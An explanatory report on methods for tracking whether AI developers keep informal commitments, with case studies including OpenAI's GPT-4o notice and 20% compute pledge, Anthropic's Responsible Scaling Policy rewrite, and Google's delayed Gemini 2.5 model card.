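# Tracking whether AI developers keep informal commitments made to outside parties

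## What is an informal commitment, and to whom is it made?

An AI company makes an informal commitment when it, or someone who represents it, tells an outside party that the company will or will not do something, and the company has not written this into a formal policy. The outside party is called the recipient and may be a government, an investor, a business partner, a donor, an evaluator who tests the company's models, or the public. Some promises to outside parties end up in a contract or a published company policy, but many do not. Nobody collects informal commitments in one place, so checking one usually begins with working out what was promised.

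One short example is a promise that Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, posted on 12 August 2025 about an older model called GPT-4o: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." To deprecate a model is to announce its withdrawal. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 five days earlier, and the software developer Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, recorded that consumers lost GPT-4o as soon as they got the new model, with no transition period. Users protested and OpenAI brought it back. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. Whether Altman kept the promise depends on whether fifteen days counts as "plenty of notice".

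### The parts of a commitment

An outsider has to work out who made the promise and to whom. The speaker's authority varies: a chief executive can speak for the whole company, but a researcher at a conference probably cannot. The recipient is less clear. Altman's post was mainly about paid users, but anyone could read it. The difference mattered in the end, because OpenAI let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after it left ordinary chats.

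The action is giving notice, and the trigger is a decision to withdraw the model. Altman attached no conditions, such as an exception for a safety problem. The evidence is easy to get, since it consists of the dates of the announcement and the removal. A stranger still can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, because Altman promised "plenty" of notice without giving a number of days. Fifteen days may be plenty for a casual user, but it looks short for the subscribers who, according to OpenAI, had asked for the model back because they needed more time to move their work.

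OpenAI makes a more specific promise to programmers who use its models through its API, the interface that connects other software to them. As of November 2026, its written policy promised at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, with much less for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Outsiders can check these periods against dates, which they can't do with a promise of "plenty" of notice. The policy page lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o in the API and 14 January 2027 as its shutdown date. That is three months' notice for a model that looks generally available, and OpenAI does not explain there why the shorter period applies. There may be a good reason, but an outsider can ask OpenAI exactly why it gave three months' notice instead of six.

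Companies can also add a deadline to a commitment after making it. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord had no dates, so nobody could have called any of the six companies late. In December the companies agreed that each would hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is still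 no date by which the auditors must finish, and the companies only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

Conditions on a commitment can be useful if the company spells them out. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows what AI companies do about extreme risks, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company to take alone. The company would commit to act once it has assurance that all its leading rivals will act too, and would explain how they could give that assurance. An outsider then has to check whether the rivals gave the assurance and whether the company acted on it.

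### What is not a promise

Plenty of sentences resemble promises. OpenAI's January 2026 notice holds several kinds on one short page:

- A promise commits the speaker to conduct: "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when."
- A statement of intention describes what the company is working towards and leaves it free to stop. OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to make progress toward" a ChatGPT for adults.
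- A forecast can turn out right or wrong, but nobody can keep it or break it: "losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating for some users."
- Advertising praises the product in terms too loose to fail, as in "stronger support for creative ideation".

A policy position is a view about what governments should do, for instance that the law should require an independent audit before a company releases a model. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, recorded support for that proposal from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. A company can hold such a view without hiring an auditor. All three first promised something close to it in the accord of September 2026, so there was no promise to track before then.

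Some statements don't fit neatly into these categories. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a second version of the GPT-4o promise in an interview with The Verge, which Techyes reproduces. He began with "My commitment is" and then said that OpenAI would "want to give people a heads up", as it does in the API and on enterprise plans. This is weaker than Altman's wording, because Turley said only that OpenAI would want to give notice, not that it would do so. But his comparison with the API provides a standard for how much notice is enough, which Altman's post lacked, so a fair reader would take the two statements together.

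Altman's remark on CNBC in September 2026 that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" describes present practice, and quoting it later as a pledge to pause would stretch its meaning. AI Lab Watch asks companies to prevent this confusion by explaining their plans for various situations while distinguishing those plans from binding commitments.

### Where promises live

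The channel through which a company makes a promise largely settles whether a stranger can find the wording later.

| Channel | Who holds the record | Who can see it | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Sender and recipient | Only they, unless someone leaks it or a court compels disclosure | Neither can alter the other's copy, though either can lose its own |
| Partnership terms | The partners | Usually only the partners | The partners can amend them together without telling anyone |
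| Blog post or web page | The company | Anyone | The company can reword or remove it at any time |
| Interview | The news outlet | The outlet's audience | The company cannot edit it, but can dispute what the speaker meant |
| Social media post | The platform and the author | Usually anyone | The author can delete it, but not other people's copies |
| Testimony | The legislature | Anyone, once the legislature publishes it | The witness can add corrections, but does not control the record |

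Outsiders mostly learn of private promises second-hand. Around the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In May 2024, Computer Weekly still had to rely on a Politico report for whether the British government's testers had received that access. Similarly, Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times story about hurried safety testing at OpenAI, which was based on internal company emails the newspaper had seen. An emailed promise to an outside party, such as an investor or an evaluator, would normally become public the same way, if at all.

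Anyone can read a promise on a company's web page, but the company controls the text. A silent edit is a change to the promise made without notice and without a record of the earlier wording. Even when a company discloses an update, the earlier wording can be lost. For example, OpenAI's help page on the GPT-4o retirement is labeled "Updated: 4 days ago". Someone reading a saved copy a year later could not tell from that label when the page was updated or what it said before.

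Social media posts can last longer than web pages because other people copy them. Willison pasted Altman's promise into a blog post, and 9to5Mac reprinted it when OpenAI announced the retirement, so the words would survive even if the original were deleted. Governments now use social media too. Trump posted the September accord on Truth Social, and the White House published the December deadlines through an account on X.

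Among the six channels, testimony leaves the most durable public record. Wei and colleagues could draw on Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate and written answers to senators' follow-up questions, as well as blog posts and comments to federal agencies. They spent nine person-hours screening three companies and warned that a longer search might have found more, so a blank entry in a survey like theirs may only mean that the search was too short.

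### Between a contract and a safety framework

An informal commitment falls between a contract and a safety framework. In a contract, two parties exchange obligations, and either can go to court if the other defaults. An informal commitment is also often addressed to someone in particular, who may rely on it, but it seldom comes with a contract's legal remedies, though courts can enforce some promises of this kind. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. No outside party signs it, and the company can loosen it, as Anthropic did early in 2026 according to the newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*. But a framework has a title and a known location, so people can compare the versions when a company weakens it, while an informal commitment has no comparable fixed location.

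Multi-company pledges, public and non-binding texts that several companies join, are close relatives, and two of them come up constantly in this field. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration; the number of signatories later rose to 16. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version of September 2023, contains eight:

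1. internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm;
2. sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
4. rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
5. marking AI-generated audio and images;
6. publishing reports on significant new models;
7. research on societal risks;
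8. building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The wording of a commitment can determine which models it covers. In July the companies defined these as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a phrase that Ee and O'Brien highlighted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. By September the comparison was with the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. The September wording would therefore cover a trailing company's best model yet, which the July wording could have missed. Ee and O'Brien also noted that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect release decisions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, gives the public any means of verifying what the companies did.

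The September text also has an expiry clause, under which the companies "intend" their commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause doesn't specify a law, a date, or who decides when a regulation covers enough. On that wording, a change of president does not end the commitments. This became relevant in early 2025, when the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had taken them off its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour them.

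The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 are easier to check. The British and South Korean governments announced them on behalf of 16 organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how the developer would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the developer would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories could change their approach later if they told the public and gave reasons. An outsider could therefore check whether each organisation had published a framework by the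 deadline, though judging its quality would be harder. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a dated change log, which shows that officials had added signatories by 7 February 2025.

### Why anyone relies on them

Informal promises are quick to make. Altman made his in one post, five days after the trouble began. Pledges among many companies take longer but are still quick compared with legislation. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had joined the ten Dumfries House Principles two months after negotiations began. Getting an informal promise also requires neither a lawyer nor a majority in parliament. According to AI Lab Watch, the company benefits too, because announcing a good practice earns it credit, makes it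 more likely to follow through, and may lead rivals to copy the practice.

Developers also often make informal commitments before any law exists. Duball describes the September 2026 accord as a stopgap, with Congress at an impasse and Trump opposed to federal legislation. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. People have long questioned whether such promises speed up legislation or reduce the pressure for it. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not say whether the first White House commitments would help bring about regulation or hinder it.

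A company that gives little to make a promise may lose little by dropping it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, responded that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His argument supports passing laws, but it does not help a recipient who has to deal with a company before they pass. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) found the model's remaining devotees begging Altman to keep it available. The clearest assurance they could cite was a six-month-old social media post.

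## How can an outsider tell whether a promise was kept, changed or broken?

An outsider does best to settle what a promise means before looking at what the company did. Anyone who already knows the outcome is tempted to pick the reading that fits it, and this goes for critics as much as for companies. The work has six steps:

1. Copy the exact wording, with its date and speaker, and save the page.
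2. List the readings that a fair-minded stranger could give those words.
3. Write down, for each reading, what evidence would show that the company kept the promise and what would show that it did not.
4. Search for that evidence.
5. Ask the company, and record its answer or its silence.
6. Assign a status and date it, because later evidence may change it.

A case involving the developer xAI shows why it helps to list a promise's possible readings early. xAI's safety framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Such an exception may be sensible, but an outsider who had worked through the framework's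 text in August would already have known whether it contained one.

Asking the company is worthwhile even when the answer is poor, because a record of its answers lets outsiders notice when its account changes. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and The Midas Project asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, as its framework seemed to require. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on an older model whose evaluations still applied. When asked a follow-up question, Google said it had in fact conducted further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher took this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model all along.

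Seven statuses cover most cases:

| Status | When to assign it |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, by the deadline if there was one |
| Kept late | The company did it after the deadline |
| Partly kept | The company did a separable part of it, or less than the stated amount |
| Openly changed | The company announced new terms before the old ones fell due, and made clear that they replaced the old ones |
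| Broken | The deadline or trigger came and the company did not act, or the company made it impossible to act |
| Not yet due | The deadline or trigger has not come |
| Cannot be verified | The evidence is out of reach, or the wording sets no standard to measure against |

A company can make its promises easier to check by publishing its past goals with their original wording, target dates and statuses, as Anthropic does for its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The target was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. An outsider could fairly record it as kept, with a note that Anthropic did the comparison itself. Anthropic also plans a policy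 framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), so as of early December 2026 it is not yet due.

Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before retiring GPT-4o belongs under "cannot be verified" because he didn't specify a number of days. A tracker could have made the promise verifiable by announcing in August 2025 that it would compare the notice with the periods OpenAI gives API customers. If the tracker had chosen that standard after learning that OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice, it would have looked as if it had picked the standard to reach a particular verdict.

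### OpenAI's 20% promise

The best known promise of this kind is one OpenAI made on 5 July 2023, when it was starting a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the promise twice. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where compute means the computing power used for AI research. Further down, it dedicated the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

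The percentage therefore applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding later purchases. The period ends in July 2027. The purpose is less clear. The promise covered more than the Superalignment team, although most people remember it as a promise to that team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". The promise did not cover everything a company might call safety, because OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and other risks.

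Other people's versions soon differed from this text. In July 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". This applied the four years to securing the compute rather than spending it, which made the promise much bigger. A year later, in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety. The letter left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence with AI safety in general, even though it cited the original announcement in a footnote.

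### How much compute was that?

OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had, so any calculation has to assume a figure. Suppose that by July 2023 it had secured enough chips to supply 100 units of compute a year for four years, and that new purchases doubled its total supply each year. Its supply would then be 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source on the team's work who said that nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table shows the calculation for each reading, and for the larger promise that the South China Morning Post's wording implies.

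| Reading | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 supply, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 supply, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 supply for three years, then 14% | 2 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of total supply as it grows | 20 | 300 | 20% |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. The invented growth rate accounts for much of this gap, and faster growth would widen it. Growth also means that the longer OpenAI waits, the smaller the share of its compute it needs to keep the promise. In the fourth year, the 14 units still owed on the back-loaded reading would be less than 2% of that year's supply. The original wording does not support the common description of the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute", which is the reading that requires the most compute.

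### The evidence and OpenAI's replies

To tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, outsiders would need to know how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it then used for superintelligence alignment. They have neither figure, so they have had to rely on testimony.

The fullest account is Kahn's, which Fortune published on 21 May 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It drew on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and when it asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Jan Leike, who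 had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Neither OpenAI nor the two executives responded to Fortune.

Six sources are a lot for a story like this, and they gave details that OpenAI could have contradicted. But they were anonymous, and were probably close colleagues with a shared grievance. Five said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman came back, while one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. According to second-hand testimony, however, employees outside the team complained that Superalignment had too much compute. Both accounts could be true, because about 25 people could have had far more compute each than their colleagues and still have had far less than a fifth of the company's total.

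The team existed for about ten months. On the invented figures, it would have received about 17 units in that time if OpenAI owed 20% every year, about 4 if OpenAI owed 5% a year, and fewer than 2 if OpenAI was leaving most of the total for the end. The account's phrase "nothing close to 20%" is incompatible with the first amount but is little help in judging whether the team received either of the others.

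OpenAI told the senators that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to the broadcaster NDTV. On 1 August 2024 Altman posted that, "as we said last july", the company was committed to "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original text supports Altman in that the compute was never for one team alone, but it does not extend the promise to all safety efforts, since OpenAI had set the new work apart from the safety of current models. OpenAI had therefore said it would keep the promise without stating an amount of compute, and had widened what would count towards it.

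The wider version may be very easy to keep. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its compute costs, and that it had paused some training of its most advanced models. This 20% is an overhead on whatever work OpenAI monitors, whereas the 20% in the promise is a share of the 2023 stock. But if OpenAI monitored work that used only 100 of the 800 units in the invented fourth year, the overhead would be 20 units, as much as the smaller readings require over all four years. It is debatable whether monitoring counts as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", but it obviously counts as a safety effort across the company.

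The promise's status in December 2026 depends on how the promise is read. If OpenAI owed the compute to the Superalignment team at a steady 20% a year, it broke the promise, and disbanding the team made it impossible to keep later. The most natural reading of the text is that 20% of the 2023 stock would go to superintelligence alignment by July 2027, through whichever teams did the work. On that reading the promise is not yet due, though the signs are poor, because the main recipient got little before it was disbanded. If July 2027 passes without figures from OpenAI, the status becomes "cannot be verified". A tracker that gives a one-word status should also state which reading it uses.

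### Counting promises that nobody can verify

Unverifiable promises are a bigger problem when someone calculates a company's overall record. If an outsider judges 8 of 20 promises kept and 5 broken but cannot verify the other 7, the usual fulfilment rate leaves out those 7 and comes to 8 out of 13, or 62%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% (8 out of 20), if the company broke all seven, to 75% (15 out of 20), if it kept them all. The evidence by itself cannot narrow that range, whose width of 35 percentage points equals the share of promises that are unverifiable.

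Anyone who quotes 62% alone is assuming that the company kept its unverifiable promises as often as the verifiable ones. That is doubtful, because the company decides what to disclose and has a strong motive to publish proof of the promises it kept. If it kept only two of the seven unverifiable promises, the true rate is 50%.

The simple rate also rewards vague promises. Suppose the company had worded three of its five broken promises so loosely that nobody could score them. It would now have 8 kept, 2 broken and 10 unverifiable, and its rate would rise from 62% to 80% with no change in its conduct. The lower bound would stay at 40%, while the upper bound would rise to 90%. The lower bound is therefore better for comparing companies, and a company can raise it by publishing evidence that it kept promises previously counted as unverifiable.

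Promises that are not yet due should stay out of the calculation. Partly kept promises need a counting rule that is announced beforehand. If three of the eight kept promises were only partly kept, the share of verifiable promises kept is 62% when those three count as kept and 38% when they don't.

### What election research offers

Political scientists have worked for decades on the same problems with parties' election promises. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017), brought together national research teams that had agreed on common definitions. It covered more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries.

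The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome that an observer could later check. A promise to raise a particular tax allowance would count, but "We will build a fairer society" would not. They then compared each pledge with laws, budgets and other records, and judged whether the government had fulfilled it fully, partly or not at all. For the main comparison, they counted a pledge as fulfilled if the government had fulfilled it at least partly. This lenient rule suits coalition politics, where a party may be able to get only half the tax cut it promised, but it would also pass a company that promised 20% and delivered 3%.

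The study found that many governing parties fulfilled most of their pledges, contrary to the common belief that politicians usually break their word. Parties that governed alone did best, and within coalitions a party did better if it held the top post or if a partner had made a similar pledge. Famous broken promises were a poor guide to how often parties kept their pledges. The same may be true of AI companies, and finding out would require tracking the promises they keep as well as those they break.

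Outsiders can judge AI developers' promises as they would a government's, by deciding what counts as a promise before checking the outcome and by separating promises a party can carry out alone from those that need partners. OpenAI controls its own compute budget much as a single-party government controls its legislation, so it has fewer excuses for breaking a promise about that budget than a company has when its promise depends on what its rivals do.

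Other parts of the method for studying election pledges carry over badly. A party's manifesto gives researchers a complete list of pledges and a natural date for judging them. No such list exists for an AI company's informal commitments, so an outsider never knows how many are missing from the count. Researchers can check election pledges against public laws and budgets, but outsiders can't check promises about compute in the same way because the records aren't public. Election researchers also discard vague statements at the start, so they measure fulfilment only among testable pledges. That omission would be more serious in AI, where so many promises are vague.

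### When may a company change a promise?

Governments drop pledges when circumstances change, and voters sometimes forgive them. Companies ask for the same understanding. The most debated case is Anthropic's 24 February 2026 change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The arguments made by the company and its critics apply equally to informal commitments.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* summarises the old policy as requiring Anthropic to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it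 has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safety measures fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by pointing to competition. He told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy includes a longer version of this argument, which is that if only careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

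Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, put more weight on faults in the old one. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic could not achieve the next safeguards the old policy seemed to demand, including protection against state-backed hackers, within about two years unless it paused, perhaps for years. He also argued that the pause would not have persuaded anyone, because failing to show that a model is safe is far from showing that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic had turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

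Karnofsky argues that when a finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered a ruinous pause, people inside the company were under "enormous" pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure but does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If this is right, a strict promise can distort the evidence that outsiders need to check it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, treats these perverse incentives as a second justification for the change, alongside the problem of competition.

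The critics reply that a promise matters only when keeping it hurts the company. If the company drops the promise once that harm becomes clear, the promise only ever described what the company wanted to do anyway. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of compute would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher quotes the prediction and thinks it came true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that outside reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had retreated from commitments to pause.

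Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of a policy like this, which gives the critics some support. The policy's changelog adds a little more. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the same month it put that standard into effect. The company said the relevant threats did not depend much on insiders stealing a model.

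But calling Anthropic's old policy "never a constraint" goes too far. According to Karnofsky, it pushed many departments that had other priorities into building defences against jailbreaks, which Anthropic would not otherwise have built to that standard. Karnofsky is an insider with an interest in saying this, though he also gives much unflattering detail about the rest of the policy. His account fits a more modest view, that a promise constrains a company until keeping it requires too great a sacrifice. The policy could make Anthropic spend money and staff time, but it probably could not have made Anthropic stop AI development for years while others continued. Outsiders who relied on it for that were mistaken, partly because of the impression Anthropic gave, for which Karnofsky accepts the company was responsible.

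Whether a change to a promise is legitimate depends on more than the harm it does. An outsider can check whether the company gave notice, gave reasons, had stated conditions under which it might change the promise, and was released from the promise by the people it was made to.

Anthropic gave the minimum notice its own rules allow. The policy requires it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, and it published the February 2026 version on that day. Some people outside the company's leadership saw previews, but everyone else learned of the change when it was already in force. The rules also require Anthropic to record the differences in the changelog. The entry for the 2024 version explains about a dozen changes. The entry for February 2026 is only a note that the policy is "a comprehensive rewrite" and a link to a summary elsewhere. Anyone comparing versions also has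 to check often, since the next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 2 April, 37 days later.

The company explained its reasons well enough that readers can examine them, even if they end up rejecting them. In a post thousands of words long, Karnofsky answers hostile questions, including what the point of commitments is if a company can revise them at any time. He replies that this revision took a year of effort, so "anytime" is the wrong word.

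The defence is weakest on the stated conditions. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post in which the nonprofit METR introduced the idea of such policies, suggested a stricter exit. A developer could continue if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy in advance, while stating that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky says that invoking the clause would have alarmed nobody. He also says it would have taught other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as these became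 inconvenient, but critics think they learned this from the rewrite.

Nobody released Anthropic from the promise, and it is hard to see who could have. The public cannot meet and vote on a release. The policy requires the board's approval, in consultation with a trust that oversees the company, but neither is an outside recipient. Some individuals had a better claim to count as recipients. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, had called the policy an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. Such assurances are informal commitments in their own right, and a new version of the policy does not withdraw them, though an ordinary employee's authority to give them is doubtful.

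In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, though it had not promised to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back a model when that seems wise without having bound itself beforehand. But the delay was far smaller than the pause in the old policy, since it postponed a release by only weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Had Anthropic released the model on time, no outsider could have pointed to a broken promise. Amodei's essay of that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier,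 Part 2* (2026), says safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and since February outsiders have had to rely mostly on their being willing.

The fairest way to score a revised promise is by when the company revised it. The promise counts as openly changed if the company revised it and said so before the trigger or deadline arrived, and as broken if the company revised it afterwards, however good its reasons. Anthropic says it made its February 2026 revision before the trigger, so that revision counts as an open change. A tracker should still list open changes separately rather than count them as kept, because otherwise a company could protect its record by rewriting each promise shortly before it fell due.

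OpenAI's handling of the 20% promise does worse on the same tests, although it attracted less argument of this sort. In an August 2024 post, Altman widened the promise's purpose from superintelligence alignment to all safety efforts, gave no reason, and presented the result as what the company had said all along. The original announcement is still on OpenAI's website with its 2023 wording, so the company has neither publicly kept to the old terms nor withdrawn them.

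## What became of promises made in public, in blog posts, interviews and testimony?

The 20% promise is hard to score because outsiders can't see how OpenAI divided up its compute. Most of the promises below concern publishing a document or releasing a model, which anyone can check. Each one is on record and has come due, and there is some public evidence of what happened next. This section includes promises that companies kept, because those get much less press. It also includes Altman's Senate testimony, because it is easy to mistake for a set of broken promises, although he promised very little in it.

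### Google's missing model card

By 2025 Google had promised more than once to tell the public how it tests its models. The White House commitments of 2023 included publishing reports on significant new models. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which Google also had to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. Both are multi-company pledges, but Google explained its conduct informally, through an executive's interview and spokespeople's statements, and made a new promise in doing so.

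Companies usually describe how they built and tested a model in a document called a model card. On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free and advertised it as beating rivals "by meaningful margins", but published no model card for it. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at the previous year's summit. Google's head of product for Gemini had already told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release.

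A week after the Fortune report, Google released a "preview" of what PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, this time with a six-page card that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" to the card, without naming them. In May it promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available, and a longer report appeared in late June.

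PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, then recruited politicians to sign its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind and published on 29 August. TIME counted 60 British parliamentarians among the signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and the campaign's page now lists 63. The signatories argued that a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timeline for its safety reports, and disclose who outside the company had tested each model, and when.

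Google replied the same day. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and other outsiders, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

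The letter slightly overstates the delay, putting the model card a month after the release when the campaign's own timeline puts it at 22 days. A bigger weakness in its case is that neither pledge sets a number of days for publishing a report, which is presumably why the signatories asked for a timeline. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before deployment, but Google said in April that it had tested the model internally, and the letter contains no evidence that it hadn't.

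The complaint about outside testers is much stronger. Fortune asked Google in April whether the British institute had been involved, and Google didn't answer. Google answered in the August statement, 157 days after the model's public release, but it named only one tester and did not describe what the institute had done or when.

Google therefore kept its promise to publish a report, if the promise is read literally. The more sensible reading is that a report should arrive with the model, because people need safety information when they start using it, and on that reading Google was late. It partly kept the promise to explain the role of outsiders. It kept the May promise of a longer report if the time is counted from the release of the final version. Nolan says the report came months after the full version, which treats the spring release as the full version.

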